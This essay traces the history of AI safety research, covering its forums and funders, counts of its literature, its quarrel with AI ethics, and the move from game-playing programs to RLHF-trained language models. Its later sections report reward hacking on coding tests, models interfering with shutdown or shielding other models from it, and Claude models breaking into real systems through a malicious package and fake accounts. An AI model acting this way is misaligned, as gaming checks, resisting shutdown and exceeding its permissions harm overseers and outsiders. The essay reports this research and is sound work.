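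On the forums, people often work unpaid, publishing research without peer review and building on each other's posts within days. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of LessWrong, describes how moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and readers vote posts up or down. In the membership figures it cites, over half the members work in computing, 67% are atheists and 64% favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Prize competitions are open to people outside this community, but the funder sets the question and picks the judges.

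Ahmed says that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that many wanted somewhere to discuss the risk without being thought strange. Some wore effective-altruist merchandise while saying they didn't really identify as effective altruists. She worries that the group's knowledge is too narrow. Members tend to come from computing, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and to have read the same few books. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism as one of "ideological homogeneity" that shuts out other voices. If the same donors pay people who learned the subject from the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and a shared mistake could last a long time.

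One way to test this is to see whether outsiders check the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded this pilot sample alone, and ordinary machine learning papers might have done no better.

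Ahmed and colleagues interpreted interviews and documents, so they can describe how people joined but can't measure how many would have joined anyway. They also began only in 2022, when they looked for safety researchers through the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund had ties to effective altruism, so their search was likely to find effective altruists. It opened only that year, and closed after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, so its money can't have caused any growth before 2020.

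Earlier records support the general picture, though, from the Singularity Institute's recruiting through LessWrong to the personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI.

### Patrons and tight networks

Ahmed notes that artificial intelligence got its name when the mathematician John McCarthy wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation, which she takes as a sign that hype was there from the start. But defenders of AI safety can also use this story. A new subject has no departments, journals or regular grants, so the first people to work on it usually depend on a patron and know each other well. AI began that way in the 1950s and still produced real results, so patronage explains how a field could start but doesn't show whether its claims are true.

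The warning about uniform thinking holds despite this defence, because a field that has outgrown its first patron can still rely on a small circle to judge its work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The Future of Humanity Institute had experienced that baggage early on, when it struggled to look academic enough.

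*A genealogy of AI safety* compared grants with papers and found that they almost never arrived together. Research on interpretability, or how a neural network works inside, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, the money came before the publications. Grants leave out what companies pay their own researchers, which probably accounts for part of the interpretability gap. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the simple explanation that donors' money produced the research.

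### Counting the literature

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, tried to measure the field by searching three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a query for each topic, such as "adversarial examples" or "reward hacking", and adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. That figure doesn't show how many relevant papers the searches missed. They didn't read all the papers, and they warned that a good deal of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and comments. MIRI had by then decided not to publish most of its research.

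They found a significant increase since 2015, driven mostly by work on interpretability and explainable AI. Papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, while hardly anything had been published on AI policy before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility, which had occupied the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, remained small topics. Value alignment was growing suddenly "from relative obscurity".

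Juric and colleagues' list of the most common tools and techniques includes deep learning (1,910 papers), decision trees (1,017) and even fuzzy systems (929), an older method for reasoning with vague categories, but not reinforcement learning. So most of this literature wasn't about game-playing programs like DQN. Most of it wasn't about the risks that worried the field's founders either, because Juric and colleagues counted anything that might make AI safer or fairer, including a great deal of work on explaining the output of ordinary business software.

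Estimates of the field's size therefore vary enormously, depending on who is counted. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research motivated by the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society, and tried to include everything in traditional formats from organisations with a strong safety focus. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a much broader estimate.

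| Source | Years | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2020 | Work from safety-focused organisations | about 360 items |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020 | Conference papers mainly about the safety of highly capable systems | 0.5%, or about 35 papers |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | All articles it classes as AI safety | 31,270 |

The first two rows are closer to the field that Bostrom and Yudkowsky started, which was still very small at the end of the 2010s. By 2025, in Silva and Oduro's count, nearly 1,300 conference papers were about safety, or 6.4% of a much larger total. Most of the growth at these conferences came after the years when DeepMind's game-playing programs were famous.

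### Harms that had already happened

In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from discrimination already built into machine learning. One of her examples was software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Crawford pointed out that the loudest voices in the superintelligence debate were affluent white men, who had less to fear from such systems.

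Critics of AI safety argue that talent, money and public attention are limited, so work on a speculative catastrophe diverts them from people who are being harmed now, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from the safety side that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

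In 2026, David Krueger traced the split between AI safety and AI ethics to the distraction argument, which he thinks treats concern as if there were only a fixed amount of it. Juric and colleagues found that publications on ethics and technical safety grew at the same time, which gives him some support. However, their search for ethics papers also picked up "friendly AI" and existential risk, so the two counts aren't fully separate. It is also not obvious that Jaan Tallinn, who gave money because he feared extinction, would otherwise have funded research on court software.

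The argument is more convincing about politicians, who can deal with only a few AI laws at a time. Ahmed believes fears about weapons and extinction have diverted effort from more practical regulation. That is plausible, but establishing it would require a study of what legislators dropped and why.

In a narrower criticism, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the categories in *Concrete Problems* with real failures of AI systems, and found that the categories covered some of what had gone wrong but left out much of the social setting. For example, a hospital might buy a program that detects a disease well in tests, then cut so many staff that nobody has time to check its mistakes. A patient could then die even though the program's objective was correct and its designers had made no error. Dario Amodei and his co-authors could answer that they had set out to study poor design, not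 to list everything that could go wrong. But a hospital manager might reasonably expect a field called "AI safety" to cover understaffing.

Ahmed also credits Raji with describing a "fallacy of functionality", the assumption that an AI system works as advertised. Someone who worries that a program will outwit humanity may overlook that it can't do its current task. This objection was stronger against the products of the 2010s than it is against current ones.

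### The argument about ideology

The harshest account of the field's origins comes from the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. As Silva and Oduro summarise it, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build and control AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future.

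Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies to eugenics, the movement that tried to "improve" populations by controlling who had children, partly because the bundle's followers value measured intelligence. In their view, these followers promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse, much as some religions do, and the fear of apocalypse makes them want to build artificial general intelligence first.

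Some of these connections are easy to document, such as the Future of Humanity Institute's early work on human enhancement and the Singularity Institute's original aim of hastening advanced AI. Sam Altman's wish to build it before Google fits the last point well.

The link to eugenics is a matter of interpretation. People can value intelligence, or want to prevent extinction, without any wish to control who has children. Stuart Russell and Jan Leike also based their reasons on how machines pursue objectives, and the soundness of that argument doesn't depend on whether a eugenicist thought of it. The history is more useful for explaining which harms the field noticed. Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and that 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. These figures can't show that ideology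 was the cause. The definitions given to the classifier assigned discrimination to ethics, which would have produced part of the gap by itself.

More recently, critics have accused companies of promoting the fear of extinction to make their products seem powerful. Krueger replies that people were worried before the companies existed. The dates support him, since Yudkowsky had turned to the problem by 2003, seven years before DeepMind and twelve before OpenAI. Companies therefore didn't invent the fear, though they may still profit from it. According to Ahmed, Gebru argues that even people who want to stop AI add to the hype by calling it so powerful.

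### Two fields that seldom meet

In 2020, some observers still saw AI safety and fairness research as a single movement. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes both Russell's centre at Berkeley and the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, to pressure from AI researchers for safe and beneficial technology. But the two fields began differently. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes how fairness research grew out of data mining, investigative journalism and discrimination law, and had its own conference. AI safety drew interest from philanthropists and held workshops at conferences run by others.

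Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics by mapping co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted 6,442 papers by their use of safety or ethics keywords and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. They emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. This reliance on a few people mostly reflects how research networks usually look, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields.

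AI safety and AI ethics papers are less openly hostile to each other than the public quarrel would suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to rate how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and checked its ratings on a sample. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 32 as attacking the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely to attack as safety papers. The researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement rose after they read its reasons, so the figures for small categories, such as attacks, are less certain than the figure for disengaged papers.

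Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and found that they differed in what they accept as evidence. Technical researchers placed less value on studies of people, such as interviews and user experiments, and worked across disciplines less often. Many respondents had attended a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the survey probably under-represents researchers with no interest in the other field.

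In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would remove the boundary between the fields. They acknowledge that many safety researchers and organisations don't talk about their field that way. In practice, the two fields meet most often over value alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 30% of the papers that brought them together dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of those that didn't. Some used a safety method, such as learning a reward from people's judgements, to study whose judgements the machine should learn from, an ethical question that the early experiments had left aside.

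## What survived the move from game-playing programs to language models?

Learning a reward from people's judgements spread further than any other piece of early safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and in 2022 it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. By then, people pictured advanced AI differently. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, the researcher Daniel Filan recalled that many people once thought the first generally intelligent system would look like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Only some of the field's predictions fit the language models that came instead.

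### Text first, rewards afterwards

DQN started each game with random weights, and everything it learned came from the screen and the score. A language model first goes through a long stage of training in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. For example, training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". To predict recipes, court judgments and arguments on internet forums, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave.

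Companies train the model on rewards only after this stage, known as pretraining. By then it can write a letter of complaint or explain a joke. The order matters for the founding argument about machines that maximise a score, because only the score guided DQN's actions, whereas rewards modify habits that a language model has already learned from people.

Language models and game-playing programs are trained in more similar ways than they seem to be. AlphaGo also imitated humans before it improved through self-play, a parallel that Filan's interviewer noted. More recently, companies have added much more reinforcement learning to the end of language models' training, where a model learns by trial and error to raise a score, as game-playing programs did. Çağatan and Zhao describe how "reasoning models" learn from rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests.

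### From Atari to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning was so hard to apply that it stayed mostly in games and simulations. Huyen (2023), who writes about machine learning, recalled that reinforcement learning and language research were developing almost separately only five years earlier.

OpenAI's safety researchers wanted to apply learning from human preferences to language models. People express complicated values in words, so a method for teaching values to machines would have to work on language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. A person picked the best of four continuations. As in the Atari experiments, a reward model learned from these choices and supplied the reward for further training. After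 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

The Atari agents had found behaviour that a fixed reward model mistakenly rated highly, and a language model could do the same with gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

reward used = predicted reward − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

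The two probabilities are the chances that the new and the original model would produce that exact text, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1. A sensible continuation has a predicted reward of 3.0, and training has made it 1,000 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.69, which leaves 2.31. A bizarre continuation has a predicted reward of 3.5, but the original GPT-2 would hardly ever have written it, and training has made it a billion times as likely. Its penalty is 2.07, which leaves 1.43, so training favours the sensible text. An Atari agent that starts from random play has no sensible earlier version to stay close to.

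Even with the penalty, when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise articles using 60,000 judgements, it learned to copy out whole sentences. They had told the judges to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and some judges may have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The judges preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The model had learned to produce what the judges approved of, as the simulated hand had when it only seemed to grasp an object.

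Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their judges more carefully, until the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers used about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion adjustable parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries.

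Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happened when they optimized summaries more and more strongly against an earlier version of the reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The Atari researchers had seen the same failure in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

The next step was to apply the method to almost anything a customer might type. A model that only predicts web pages might continue a request for a recipe with three more requests, as on a forum. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called predicting web text "misaligned" with the aim of following instructions. Their team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's attempts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on both to produce InstructGPT.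 People preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

Ouyang and colleagues traced the method to the experiments with robots and Atari games. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had worked on those experiments too. The group also admitted that its training aligned the model with the preferences of its contractors and researchers, not with human values in general.

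When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with conversations added to the training data. Meta's bot, released two weeks earlier, used the same underlying technology but hadn't been refined this way, and made much less of an impression. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed both trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive and the over-optimisation that had also spoiled the Reddit summaries.

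### Games without instructions

Language models have become good at games they were never built for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a charity, has created dozens of new games to test general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes them as simple turn-based puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players are not told the rules or the aim. They have to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win, and they score higher for using fewer moves.

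People could solve every game, most in a few minutes. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified that run, which used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results.

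In 2011 Shane Legg said he would see learning and transfer across a wide range of games as a sign that human-level AI was close. A language model has now come much nearer to that milestone than any of DeepMind's game players did in the 2010s. Legg was right that playing a wide range of games would be a sign of general ability, but most of the model's ability came from training on text.

### Cheating on the test

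Reward hacking is the early prediction that has held up best. In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reported that several models from more than one developer had exploited bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the problems.

While collecting difficult programming tasks for *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) discovered by accident that coding models search for existing solutions. Gui gave the models 20 tasks from three large software projects, including Linux, and made the finished answers unavailable by cutting off the internet and removing later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for them, first in the project's records and then across the rest of the computer. Most began by trying to solve the task and searched when they got stuck, and they rarely searched on easy tasks.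 Some of the searches Gui counts, such as listing the installed software, could also be part of honest debugging, so the exact frequency is debatable.

Gui attributes the habit to earlier training in which the model could find the answers, and calls it a "learned shortcut" rather than a sign of intelligence. The CoastRunners boat learned to circle its lagoon in much the same way, but a language model can also describe what it is doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning, often presenting the trick as legitimate problem-solving.

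One proposed protection is to train a model to have a good character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this on a small open model, which it then rewarded on programming exercises that the model could pass by cheating. The paper measured the effect on other exercises whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution would always fail. The character training did not prevent the cheating. The experiment rewarded bad behaviour on purpose, so the result gives little idea of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

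In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues predicted that better learning systems would find more intricate loopholes. MIRI's report cites several sources that describe exploits becoming more complex and taking more steps, which supports this prediction.

### Switching the machine off

The evidence on shutdown is more mixed. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) gave language models tasks to finish on a computer that was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. This looks like the self-protection that Steve Omohundro predicted for a chess robot.

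Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety. If a model is told to complete every task and also to allow a shutdown, it is unclear which instruction takes priority. When Schlatter's group, Palisade Research, removed the ambiguity, resistance fell but often didn't disappear. In one version of the prompt, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, the group told the model that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

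Schlatter et al. also found that models differed widely and, strangely, were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message. This doesn't follow from Omohundro's argument. A robot that resists shutdown because it has calculated that it would miss chess games should resist wherever the order is written. The effect is easier to explain if training on long tasks has taught the models to get round whatever stops them from finishing, sometimes including a shutdown.

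A second Google DeepMind result supports the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Companies' real prompts almost never contain such language. But the same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown, even though the prompts didn't stress any goal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model with which it had previously had good interactions. This is also hard to explain with the founding argument, since protecting another model doesn't help a model finish its own task, but loyalty to colleagues is a common theme in human writing.

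Outside such tests, the most serious assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without any human knowing. METR did not report that any agent had done so.

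### Knowing what people want

Any current language model can explain why a family would object if a robot cooked their cat, to use Stuart Russell's example. It learned this from text, without anyone writing down a list of human values, which the early literature had treated as nearly impossible. Bill Hibbard's claim that a very capable machine would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces looks more plausible now than when Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked it.

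Yudkowsky also argued that a machine could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still pursue something else. METR's tests support this second argument. The cheating models broke the rules even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed the behaviour when asked.

New results from the old gridworlds make it easier to measure the gap between understanding an objective and achieving it. Çağatan and Zhao told one language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective in the boat race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, where they expected a maximum of about 45. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the missing instruction, but even with it the model reached only about half of the available score.

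Bostrom would not have been surprised that useful, well-behaved systems came first. In *Superintelligence* he imagined decades in which AI ran trains, cars and household robots, mostly as intended and with occasional mishaps, before the treacherous turn. His defenders fairly point out that he expected obedience to get easier for a while. But this also makes his theory hard to test, because good behaviour today counts neither for nor against it.

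### Four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published the fullest account of a serious failure, an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a secret "flag" on a target machine. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a contractor's faulty set-up had left the connection open.

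Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers doubted that this belief was guiding the model. They reran the episode from various points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model was more likely to mention possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual computer outputs from the incident, without what had come before, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic called the two faults recklessness and biased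 reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, though in most reruns it carried on.

In these cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models' behavior is closer to Russell's warning about variables left out of an objective than to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They ignored the interests of strangers because those interests didn't affect finding the flag, not because the models were waiting for a chance to take over.

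This is only partly reassuring. Under later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors also accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The finding about concealment doesn't cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the same model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. In its October assessment of that test, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company was also investigating its own product, although it has given METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

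In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's best guess is that changes to its training lowered the rate. If so, engineers made the sort of repair that Yann LeCun expected of them, but an accident came first, as Russell had expected.

### Who changed their minds

Interest in alignment surged among AI researchers from about 2020, which David Krueger attributes mainly to alignment's usefulness. Models like GPT-3 had impressive abilities, but getting them to do what people wanted took special skill. When students asked to work on the problem, their professors told them it was a waste of time, much as an earlier generation of professors had said about deep learning. Within a few years, most of the field accepted that there was an alignment problem but still denied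 that it could lead to extinction.

From 2021, and especially in 2022, Krueger noticed that professors who had been in AI at least as long as he had were coming to him worried about human extinction and asking what they should do. People with such worries would naturally seek him out, so he probably saw more of them than his colleagues did. The surveys of AI researchers found no rise in the median estimate of the probability of disaster between 2016 and 2022.

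The most prominent changes of mind about AI's dangers came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio, who had dismissed such fears on the radio in 2015, signed a call in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and soon afterwards published an essay on how an AI might go rogue. Both men had known about DQN and AlphaGo for years without raising a public alarm, and changed their minds because of the language models of 2022 and 2023.

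In April 2023, Krueger (2023) was still asking in *Facing ai extinction* why so many AI researchers played down the risk. He began with a White House press secretary who couldn't help laughing when asked at a press conference about everyone on Earth dying. The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that Krueger had initiated, came out at the end of May. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody laughed when a reporter raised the subject at the White House that week. Gizmodo counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman. The heads of the other leading laboratories also signed, as did Hinton and Bengio.

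People who disagree about a lot can sign a sentence that short. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought catastrophic risk from AI and robotics was worth worrying about, mainly because such systems act on the physical world and a single flaw can affect all of them at once. That October, Hinton, Bengio, Krueger and other senior researchers, including Dawn Song and the robotics specialist Pieter Abbeel, made a longer case in *Managing AI Risks* (2023).

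MIRI began in 2000 by trying to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, and later spent a decade looking for a mathematical theory of safe agents. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were now policy and public communication. It wants an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better, though it has kept some technical research going. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

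### Vindicated, or about another machine?

Krueger thinks events have proved the early worriers right. In the 2010s most AI researchers treated control as a non-issue, and it is now a central problem at every leading laboratory. Machines do exploit badly chosen rewards and sometimes resist shutdown, and one has attacked strangers to finish an exercise. He told Merion West that unless governments change course, he considers human extinction "more likely than not".

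The other reading is that the founders described an alien agent, indifferent to people and with one fixed goal for the whole world, and that nobody has built one. A language model's behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions, its failures have mostly stayed within the task it was given, and it shows detailed knowledge of what people want. Two of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that only systems with enough agency were worth worrying about, and that a language model by itself has no long-term goals. Several interviewees said that one of the field's mistakes was relying too much on theoretical argument.

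The second reading describes the language models of 2022 better than those of 2026. Companies now train models to work for hours or days towards a result that a computer can check, so the models share some of the features that made score-maximising programs seem dangerous. The break-ins happened during runs of 10 to 34 hours. So far there is good evidence of models pursuing a task too single-mindedly, but much less of models having goals that outlast the task. The argument that AI could take over depends on such goals.

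Filan warns both camps that people expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo when AlphaGo was the latest success, and that they now expect it to resemble a language model. He suspects that the first general AI will differ from today's language models about as much as those models differ from AlphaGo.
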